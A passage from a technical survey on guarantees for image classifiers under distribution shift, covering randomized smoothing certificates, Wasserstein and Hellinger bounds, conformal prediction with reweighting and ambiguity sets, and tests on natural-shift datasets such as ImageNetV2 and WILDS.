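The hue and random-channel guarantees hold for shifts of any size only because the classifier discards the information that the shift alters. They also require the new population to consist of exact transformations of old images. If a new camera changes the colours and slightly blurs the picture, the distance between the old and new populations is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather and facial expression to future work.

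### Why one noisy copy per image is enough

Each certificate took about 25 seconds to compute, with $10^5$ samples and 99.9% confidence. Pointwise randomized smoothing typically uses that many samples for a single image, because it has to establish how often that image gets its most common label. Kumar and colleagues need only the noise accuracy over the population, so one noisy copy per image is enough. Each independently drawn image then gives a single success or failure, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the total.

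At test time, the classifier also runs only once per image, so it is as fast as the original network. But the same image can get different labels on different runs, and the guarantee is only marginal.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If the 100,000 samples came from these, each image appeared about ten times, and the samples weren't independent draws from the population. The effect on the published figures is probably small, because with 10,000 independent images, a 99.9% lower bound would be about 1 percentage point below a measured accuracy of 88%, compared with 0.3 points with 100,000.

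The theorem also covers attacks, because an attacker who changes images by an average of $\varepsilon$ produces a population within that distance of the original. It limits the difference in accuracy in both directions, so an evaluator can test on the altered population and bound accuracy on the original. Kumar and colleagues apply this to photographs subtly altered to make them useless for training. If the noisy classifier does well on held-out altered photographs, it must also do fairly well on unaltered ones.

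### Training for the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust optimization trains a network to have a low average loss on the worst population in an ambiguity set. A direct search over populations is impractical, but a duality theorem replaces it with a separate search around each input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, apply this theorem to neural networks. If $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared distance that inputs move, the worst average loss is

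$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\,\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(\phi(f(x'),Y)-\gamma\lVert x'-X\rVert_2^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving an input. Suppose the loss near an input rises at a rate $g$ in the steepest direction. Moving the input by $t$ raises the loss by $gt$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma t^2$, so the largest net gain is $g^2/(4\gamma)$. With the best value of $\gamma$, the shift raises the average loss by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$, which is the typical distance moved times the typical slope.

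Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ instead of $\varepsilon$ during training. Their method works like PGD training, but it uses 15 gradient steps per image to search for the highest penalised loss. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak, which these steps can approach. The guarantee therefore requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and it covers only small shifts because $\gamma$ must be large. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. On MNIST, the network was at least 99% accurate and withstood small attacks better than a normally trained one.

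The certificate for unseen data adds a term that accounts for the finite training sample and grows with the number of parameters. Sinha and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit this term from their plotted certificates.

A bound on the loss is also not a bound on accuracy. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with perfect accuracy throughout the ambiguity set can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy loss than one with accuracy near zero. With ten classes, a network that always assigns the correct label a probability slightly above 10%, and every other label slightly less, is always right but has a loss of about 2.3. A network that splits its probability almost evenly between the correct label and one wrong label, slightly favouring the wrong one, is always wrong but has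 a loss of about 0.7. The paper also reports pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

A very low loss guarantees some accuracy. Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2$, so a worst-case average loss of 0.1 limits the error rate to about 14%.

### Attacks on the whole population

A limit on the average change gives an attacker more freedom than the same limit on each image. Suppose one image needs a change of 2/255 to cause an error and another needs 14/255. An attacker limited to 8/255 per image can cause only the first error, but one limited to an average of 8/255 can cause both.

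*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared limits on the change to each image with limits on the root-mean-square change over all images, using leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When each image's pixel values could change by at most 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66%. It fell to 45.46% when the same limit applied to the root-mean-square change instead. For $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, the accuracies were 75.78% and 61.69%, respectively.

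Even these lower figures probably overstate worst-case accuracy. Le and colleagues search for the nearest misclassified input around each image, then calculate how best to divide the attacker's budget among images. On one CIFAR-10 network, their attack reduced accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 46.71% for the attack of Bai, Jiang and colleagues. Under a limit on the plain average change, accuracy was at most 12.89%, compared with 84.59% on clean images. Any valid accuracy guarantee for this network under pixel-level Wasserstein shifts of this size can be no higher than these figures.

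Bai, Jiang and colleagues also derive a fast approximation to the lowest accuracy in the ambiguity set, using the slope of the loss much as the example above does. It took at most 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But the approximation is reliable only for small shifts. At 8/255 per image, the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under attack for some networks, so it can't serve as a certificate.

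### Bounds that treat the network as a black box

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no noise, gradients or smoothness. They treat the square root of each population's density as a vector of length 1, so the Hellinger distance determines the angle between the two vectors. If $r_p$ and $r_q$ are the old and new error rates, their bound simplifies to

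$$r_q\le\sin^2(a+b),\qquad\text{where}\quad \sin^2 a=r_p,\quad \cos b=1-H^2,$$

provided that $a+b$ is at most 90 degrees. For the pneumonia example with an old error rate of 5%, $a$ is 12.9 degrees, $b$ is 11.1 degrees, and the new error rate is at most 16.6%.

Total variation gave a limit of 9.9% for the same shift. The Hellinger limit is higher because it covers every population within a distance of 0.137, including some where errors increase more. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They drew 100,000 random mixes of classes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews, and the bounds always held but were clearly loose.

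The bound can also be tight. In a coloured version of MNIST, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red in the training images, and the colours are reversed in the test images. A classifier that relies on colour is always right on the training colours and always wrong on the reversed ones. If 10% of a mixed population has reversed colours, the bound on the error rate is 10%, which is exactly this classifier's error rate.

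Because the method needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, Weber and colleagues could compute bounds that hold with 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network. They also compared their bound with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues on small networks and artificial Gaussian data, and theirs was much tighter. Such data suits the Hellinger distance because a Gaussian population still overlaps with the original after a small shift. Photographs from a new camera may not overlap with the old ones at all, in which case the bound gives no information.

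Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise to the images, which makes even populations that were disjoint overlap. The total variation distance between the noisy populations is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

### Combining shift bounds with verification

Verifiers can also supply a bound for shifted populations, by limiting how fast a network's output changes. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose

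$$\text{new risk}\ \le\ \text{old risk}+\varepsilon L,$$

where $L$ is a certified Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of the input. This needs no noise at the time of use, but, as with pointwise certificates, a loose $L$ makes the bound useless.

The bound is also false under covariate shift, which Gokavarapu and colleagues assume. Suppose all old inputs are cats just to the left of a boundary, and all new ones are dogs just to the right of it. A network that always answers "cat" has $L=0$, so the bound implies no increase in risk, but its error rate rises from 0% to 100%. The proof compares the losses at two different inputs using the label distribution of only one of them. The inequality holds if inputs keep their labels as they move, as Kumar and colleagues assume.

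*Concave Certificates* (2026) replaces the single constant with a measure of how much the loss can grow over different distances. It gives both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case risk, so a user can see how loose the certificate might be.

### Who chooses the radius

All these guarantees depend on a specified radius, which a developer can choose as a design requirement. In the earlier example with 85% accuracy and $\sigma=0.5$, a minimum acceptable accuracy of 80% allows an average shift of up to 0.063. Someone still has to show that the actual shift is within that limit.

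Estimating the distance from data is difficult. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance is still largely an open problem for realistic tasks. For the Wasserstein distance, Bai, Jiang and colleagues cite a bound on the average distance between a population and a random sample of $N$ inputs from it, which shrinks only as $N^{-1/m}$ in $m$ dimensions. Halving this bound takes $2^m$ times as many inputs, or about $10^{925}$ times as many for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so the distance may shrink faster in practice. But even with 20 effective dimensions, halving the bound would take about a million times as many images.

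*Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026) computes a high-confidence upper bound on the distance between an unknown population and an approximation built from samples. It divides the input space into cells and computes binomial bounds on the probability of each. Inputs could lie anywhere within their cells, so a small upper bound on the distance requires small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

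Paired data can avoid the problem, because any coupling gives an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. For example, a developer replacing a camera can photograph the same scenes with both cameras and average the distances between the paired images. If the distances are bounded, an ordinary confidence bound on their average is enough, regardless of the number of pixels. Pairing doesn't help when the new population contains different scenes or patients.

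Labelled examples from the new population largely remove the need for a radius, since a random sample of 1,000 labelled images is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The theorems are therefore most useful before deployment, or when labels are slow or expensive to obtain.

### When labels change too

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues doesn't allow label frequencies to change, but there is a simple remedy. If the images of each class shift by an average of at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem applies to each class separately. With old accuracy $A_y$ on class $y$, the new accuracy is at least

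$$\sum_y q(y)\,\big(A_y-\psi(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Suppose a noisy classifier is right on 95% of healthy patients and 60% of pneumonia patients. If pneumonia rises to 5% of patients, the change in frequencies alone lowers its accuracy to 93.3%. If the images also shift by 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy with $\sigma=0.5$ is 85.3%. If the new frequencies are unknown, the guarantee drops to 52.0%, because it must hold even if every patient has pneumonia.

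No such remedy exists when the correct label for a given input changes. Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which the inputs move by an arbitrarily small distance, every label changes from 0 to 1, and the error rate of a fixed classifier rises from 0% to 100%. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal such a change. A total variation or Hellinger guarantee covers it if the radius is measured on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, but checking that the new population falls within that radius requires labels from that population.

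## Guarantees obtained by calibrating on held-out data

The bounds in the previous section limit how often a classifier's unmodified answers can be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, fixes the error rate in advance and makes the answers less specific where necessary. The classifier returns a prediction set, such as "wolf, coyote or dog", and the guarantee applies to its coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. A set that lists every label has 100% coverage, so the difficulty is keeping the sets small.

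### Turning scores into prediction sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. It also needs a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the label $y$ fits the input $x$ badly. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. With $n$ calibration examples and a target coverage $c$, the procedure is:

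1. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example.
2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k$ is $(n+1)c$ rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is $1{,}000\times 0.9=900$. If the 900th smallest score is 3, the prediction set contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

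The proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. If there are no ties, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, so the coverage is 900/1,000. In general, the coverage is $k/(n+1)$, and ties can only raise it.

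The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so a poor network gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration examples, a 90% target makes $k$ larger than $n$, and the set must include every label.

### How much coverage depends on the calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be somewhat higher or lower. Replace each score by its percentile in the population, and the calibration scores become $n$ random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the $k$-th smallest of them, which has a standard deviation of about

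$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

When split conformal prediction targets 90% coverage, the standard deviation of actual coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples, 0.9 points with 999 and 0.3 points with 9,999. With 999 examples, coverage is between 88% and 92% for roughly 96% of calibration sets, and below 90% for almost half of them.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, under which coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The threshold comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 999 examples, 95% confidence and a 90% target, at most 84 calibration examples may score above the threshold, because a true miss rate of 10% would produce so few misses less than 5% of the time. The threshold is therefore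 the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

### What a shift does to the proof

If the new example comes from a different population, its rank is no longer equally likely to take every value. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the effect on coverage with 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, predicting a range of numbers instead of a set of labels. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ranges with a 90% target had an average coverage of 90.2% without a shift. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain wing shapes and sound frequencies.

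Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance $d$ between the two populations, for the same reason that accuracy can't. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) combines this loss with the effect of a finite calibration set. With confidence $1-\alpha$ over the calibration set,

$$\text{new coverage}\ \ge\ c-d-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

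In the pneumonia example, $d$ is 0.049. With $c=0.9$ and 999 calibration examples, coverage is at least 80.8% with 95% confidence. More calibration data would shrink the last term, but the 4.9 points lost to the shift would remain.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

Suppose 10% of a car's calibration images show night scenes, but 50% of the images it takes in use do. If this is a covariate shift and the developer knows the new proportions, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Each input gets the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, its density in the new population divided by its density in the old one. The weight is 5 for a night image and about 0.56 for a day image.

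To see why this works, imagine the calibration examples and the new one in a single pile, with no record of which is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given example is the new one is proportional to its weight, because moving it from the old population to the new one multiplies its density by $w$. A calibration example $x_i$ therefore counts for

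$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

instead of $1/(n+1)$. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all calibration examples up to that score add up to $c$. The new input $x$ has a share too, which counts as an infinitely high score. If this share exceeds $1-c$, the set has to list every label.

On the wing data, reweighting with the true weights brought average coverage back to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more between splits, because a few examples with large weights had most of the influence. Tibshirani and colleagues describe this with an effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is only about 360 for the 999 images in the driving example.

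The proof holds only under covariate shift, and only if every new input could also have come from the old population. It also requires the weights, which are based on the density ratio between the new and old inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that this ratio is high-dimensional and has to be known exactly or approximated well. Developers usually have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

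Park and colleagues extend the PAC guarantee to covariate shift by rejection sampling. If the largest possible weight is $b$, they keep each calibration example with probability $w(x)/b$. The remaining examples are independent draws from the new population, so the Clopper-Pearson argument applies to them directly. On average, only $n/b$ examples remain. In the driving example, $b$ is 5, so the program keeps all the night images and one in nine of the day images, about 200 in total. At most 12 of those, or 6%, may be misses, compared with 8.4% when all 999 images are used.

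When the weights are estimates, Park and colleagues compute an interval for each one and choose a threshold that works for every combination of weights inside the intervals. They tested this on nine shifts of ImageNet and DomainNet (a collection of images in different styles), including synthetic corruptions and adversarial attacks. Their method kept the miss rate below 10% on all nine, but neither ordinary calibration nor the reweighting of Tibshirani and colleagues did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reweighting, which guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets.

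### Changes in the frequency of labels

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version of reweighting to Podkopaev and Ramdas. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes that these weights are easier to estimate because there is only one per class.

The weights can still be very uneven. In the pneumonia example, a patient with the disease has a weight of 50 (5% divided by 0.1%), so rejection sampling keeps only about 20 of 999 patients. Establishing 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 patients, even if none of them is a miss ($0.9^{29}=0.047$). With only 20, the program would have to answer "pneumonia or healthy" for everyone.

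Using a separate threshold for each class, called Mondrian conformal prediction, makes weights unnecessary. If coverage is 90% among both patients with pneumonia and healthy ones, it is 90% for any mixture of the two. The method needs at least nine cases of pneumonia, and about a thousand to reduce the standard deviation of coverage in that class to 1 percentage point. A random sample of patients would have to be very large to include that many, but the hospital can collect the cases separately because the method requires exchangeability only within each class.

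*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the idea to groups that overlap, such as age bands and sexes, and to groups that depend on both the input and the label. Each group's coverage error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calibration examples per group. The guarantee also holds for any new population whose density ratio is a weighted combination of the chosen groups. Bairaktari and colleagues add that a guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible unless the prediction sets are too large to be useful.

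### Limiting the shift when its direction is unknown

If a developer can't say which inputs will become more common, the threshold has to work for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Conformal prediction makes this easier because a distribution affects coverage only through the scores of the true labels. Even if the inputs are images with thousands of pixels, the developer only has to consider shifts in the distribution of a single number, the true label's score.

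Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi developed a method for ambiguity sets based on $f$-divergences. Take the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages $(q/p-1)^2$ over the old population. If it is at most $r$, an event with probability $u$ in the old population has a probability of at least

$$u-\sqrt{r\,u\,(1-u)}$$

in the new one. The event of interest is that the score stays below the threshold. To guarantee 90%, the developer raises the old coverage $u$ until this expression reaches 0.9. If night images rise from 10% to 15%, the divergence is $0.05^2/(0.1\times 0.9)=0.028$, and the threshold becomes the 940th smallest of 999 scores. If they rise to 50%, the divergence is 1.78 and the threshold is the 995th.

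Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, object that $f$-divergences exclude new populations with values that never occur in the old one. Their ambiguity set allows such values by building the shift in two steps. First, every score may move by up to $\varepsilon$, as when a new camera adds a little noise to each picture. Then a fraction $\rho$ of the population may move anywhere, as when some pictures show unfamiliar scenes or have the wrong label. This $\rho$ is unrelated to the tolerance $\rho$ in quantile accuracy, which is a share of the random perturbations of one input.

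The new threshold follows from how much damage each step can do. Let $F(t)$ be the share of old scores that are at most $t$.

1. An old score of at most $t-\varepsilon$ is still at most $t$ after the first step. Coverage at the threshold $t$ is then at least $F(t-\varepsilon)$.
2. The second step can lift at most a fraction $\rho$ of the population above $t$. The new coverage is therefore at least $F(t-\varepsilon)-\rho$.
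3. To make this equal to $c$, choose $t$ so that $F(t-\varepsilon)=c+\rho$. The threshold is

$$t=F^{-1}(c+\rho)+\varepsilon.$$

No lower threshold works for every distribution in the ambiguity set, because a shift can raise every score by $\varepsilon$ and then move scores that are just below the threshold to above it.

With a finite calibration set, using the $k$-th smallest score plus $\varepsilon$ as the threshold gives average coverage of at least $k/(n+1)-\rho$. For 999 examples, a 90% target and $\rho=0.02$, the threshold is the 920th smallest score plus $\varepsilon$. If the score is a negative log-probability, $\varepsilon=0.5$ multiplies the minimum probability a label needs to enter the set by 0.61. Once $\rho$ reaches 0.1, no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage, because the true label could fall outside the set for the entire displaced fraction.

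*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and gives a version with a stated confidence when $\rho=0$. The second step above holds for every calibration set, so it can also be combined with the Clopper-Pearson threshold. At 95% confidence, the developer would then add $\varepsilon$ to the 934th smallest score instead of the 920th.

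Unlike the theorem of Kumar and colleagues in the previous section, this guarantee allows labels to change for up to a fraction $\rho$ of the population. The difficult part is $\varepsilon$, because a limit on how far the images move gives a limit on how far the scores move only if the score's Lipschitz constant is known. *CalPro* (2026), a study of protein structure prediction, calls guarantees based on Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distances "vacuous for deep networks".

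### Tests on noisy digits and wildlife photographs

Aolaritei and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where they added uniform noise to MNIST and ImageNet test images and replaced 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels with neighbouring ones. Setting $\rho$ was easy because it is the share of replaced labels. For $\varepsilon$, an estimated Lipschitz constant gave a very loose bound, so they set the constant to 2 by hand.

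Over 30 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov sets kept at least 90%. The $\chi^2$ method also reached the target, but only after the researchers tuned its radius separately for each shift. Its sets were about as large as the Lévy-Prokhorov sets on ImageNet and considerably larger on MNIST. Since the constant of 2 was not a proven limit, the coverage in these tests is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

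They also used iWildCam, a dataset of photographs in 182 classes from automatic wildlife cameras. They calibrated on photographs from camera positions that also appeared in the training data, then tested on new positions, where the background, lighting and mix of animals differ. They tried values of $\varepsilon$ up to 2 and $\rho$ up to 0.02, and the settings that just reached 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 classes.

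Seven of the 182 candidate settings could be useful to an ecologist sorting photographs. But the researchers could identify them only by checking coverage on the labelled test photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have chosen them in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues say that automatic ways to estimate the two parameters would be very useful. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) addresses a similar problem by using unlabelled new inputs to estimate how much a shift reduces coverage.

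Another way to keep the correction small is to bring the calibration data closer to the conditions in use. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle moving among pedestrians and other cars. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the traffic density or visibility that the vehicle observes, so the Lévy-Prokhorov correction only has to cover the gap between synthetic and real behaviour, though the size of that gap is still an assumption. In a simulator, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on fixed data.

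### The cost of each repair

The table compares the repairs on the shift from the driving example, assuming 999 calibration images and a 90% target. Without correction, the threshold is the 900th smallest score.

| Repair | What the developer has to know | Night images rise from 10% to 15% | Night images rise from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weight of every image | Worth about 970 images | Worth about 360 images |
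| Rejection sampling | Weight of every image | About 670 images left | About 200 images left |
| $\chi^2$ ambiguity set | Limit on the divergence | 940th smallest score | 995th smallest score |
| Lévy-Prokhorov set, $\varepsilon=0$ | Limit on the displaced fraction | 950th smallest score | Every label |
| Separate day and night thresholds | Which images show night scenes | No change | No change |

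The main drawback of reweighting and rejection sampling is that they leave less usable calibration data. Their prediction sets may even become smaller if the new inputs are easier than the old ones. Ambiguity sets use all the data but enlarge the prediction sets for every input, even if the actual shift is harmless, because they must also cover a shift of the same size towards the hardest inputs. Separate thresholds work for any mix of day and night. However, the night threshold is calibrated on only about 100 images, so its coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and it offers no protection if the night scenes themselves change.

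A larger prediction set isn't always an acceptable trade-off. If a car has to decide whether to brake, a set containing both "pedestrian" and "shadow" is in effect an abstention, and the system needs a safe way to respond to it.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same reasoning to errors other than a missing label. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 and a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, so that the loss never rises. For a maximum expected loss $\beta$, the rule is to choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

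$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\ \le\ \beta,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on calibration example $i$. The 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new example. If the new loss were known, one could choose $\lambda$ so that the average over all $n+1$ examples was at most $\beta$, and by exchangeability the new example's expected loss would be at most $\beta$ too. Putting in the worst possible value can only make $\lambda$ more cautious. When the loss is 1 for a missed label, $n=999$ and $\beta=0.1$, the rule allows 99 misses and gives the 900th smallest score again.

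### Replacing a certificate with a calibrated proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues use conformal risk control to reduce the computation required for randomized smoothing. Their smoothed ImageNet classifier needs 2,000 passes through the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 passes with a proxy that adds noise to the image once and accepts the label if the network's score for it is above $\lambda$.

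A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a predicted label that an attacker has changed. The method guarantees that false approvals make up at most 5% of all inputs on average, even if the attacker perturbs every input by up to the radius $r$. This guarantee is marginal, unlike that of smoothing, which certifies each image separately.

Calibration requires 200 to 500 clean images without labels. The program runs the full certificate on each of them and records a loss of 1 if the certificate fails but the proxy approves a noisy copy. A certified image can't cause a false approval, so its loss is always 0. An attacker can also influence the proxy's decision, and the proxy therefore has to meet a stricter limit on the clean images:

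$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the smoothing argument, the average rate of false approvals under an attack of size $r$ is at most 5% if the average rate without an attack is low enough. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.14$, a rate of at most 2.7% without an attack is sufficient.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet. In the fallback variant, the program runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image.

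| Radius | Limit on clean images | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Total passes with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.06% | 56.11% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.65% | 29.01% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.54% | none | – |

At a radius of 0.14, certification takes 1 pass instead of 1,950. Choosing the label still takes 50 passes, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction. However, the proxy abstains more often, rejecting 44% of images, while smoothing leaves 30% uncertified. The share of images that are both approved and correctly labelled falls from 56.08% to 48.53%.

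The proxy becomes less useful at larger radii because the limit on clean images tightens quickly. Because of the 1 in the calibration rule, even a perfect record on $n$ images can't establish a rate below $1/(n+1)$. A limit of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images, more than the researchers used, so the proxy had to reject every image. A variant that runs each calibration image 20,000 times gets more information from the same images. On a vision transformer at a radius of 0.75, it approved 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

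The fallback variant approves 72.35% of images at a radius of 0.14, slightly more than smoothing alone. The extra 2.29% are images that the proxy approved although the full certificate would have failed, so they are not a gain in proven robustness. The fallback variant also saves less computation than the proxy alone. The reported total of 829 passes is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images, but its approval rate of 56.11% implies that it rejects 43.9%, which would raise the total to about 907. Zargarbashi and colleagues regard early-stopping methods such as Voráček's, which keep the guarantee for each image, as complementary and leave combining them to future work.

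### Where the proxy's average can mislead

Since the 5% limit is an average, the false-approval rate can be higher for some classes than others. In a CIFAR-10 test at a radius of 0.12, where the limit on clean images was 2.97%, the rate ranged from 2.08% for dogs to 3.46% for trucks. The share of approved images that lacked a full certificate varied more, with about 12% for cats and deer compared with 3.8% for ships. These figures matter more to a user who sees only the approvals. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but they need more calibration images.

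The average also covers different calibration sets, so the false-approval rate with any one set can differ from it. In the same test, the rate's standard deviation was 1.68 percentage points with 100 calibration images, 0.76 with 500 and 0.34 with 5,000.

Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee covers attacks on the clean images but no longer holds if the distribution of those images shifts. They propose recalibrating on a few recent images, which is easier than for ordinary conformal prediction because the images need no labels. They also assume that an attacker can perturb images but can't choose which images arrive. An attacker who could choose them could push the false-approval rate well above 5% by submitting only the kind the proxy handles badly. They suggest using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should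 go to the full certificate.

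## Tests on shifts that occur in real data

The guarantees described so far hold for noise that an evaluator specifies, or for every population within a chosen distance of the original one. When a hospital buys a new scanner, nobody specifies the noise or measures the distance. Researchers therefore also test networks, including those trained to withstand artificial noise, on data from new places and times.

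### What the test sets contain

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. The main synthetic collection is ImageNet-C. The version used in *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to ImageNet's test images, each at five strengths. The table lists natural test sets. The last three come from WILDS, a collection of shifts from practical applications.

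| Test set | New inputs |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 photographs, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photographs from camera positions absent from the training data |
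| FMoW | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, for networks trained on images from 2002 to 2013 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data |

People classify ImageNetV2 images about as accurately as the original ImageNet test images, so harder or mislabelled pictures do not fully explain why networks are less accurate on ImageNetV2.

### Training against synthetic shifts

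Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Of these networks, 86 had some feature meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or training on altered images. More accurate networks also tend to do better on new data, so the study measured how far each network exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{new accuracy}-b(\text{old accuracy}),$$

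where $b$ is a curve fitted to 78 networks with ordinary training.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness under corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness under attacks. The correlations may be low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied, but that also means the training methods did little to improve it. The only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on much larger and more varied datasets, and it did not always help. One such network lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another, trained on 300 million images, did no better than expected.

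There were exceptions. On video, where a network had to classify the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames correctly, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy so much that these networks were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than comparable ordinary networks. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network gained 5.7 points of actual accuracy.

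A guarantee that a network is 90% accurate under Gaussian noise still holds despite these results, but the figure is a poor guide to the network's accuracy on new photographs.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy was a much better guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on old and new data. After they applied $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, the points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on FMoW. Longer training, more data from the old population and different architectures mostly moved a model along the line.

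A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Take two Gaussian classes, and let the shift multiply the distance between their centres by $a$ and the standard deviation by $c$. It also moves the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to the one that a linear classifier uses, so it has little effect, and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

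With $a/c=0.7$, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%, and 99% falls to 94.8%. The argument requires a direction that doesn't depend on the classifier, so the relationship can fail if an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the classifier.

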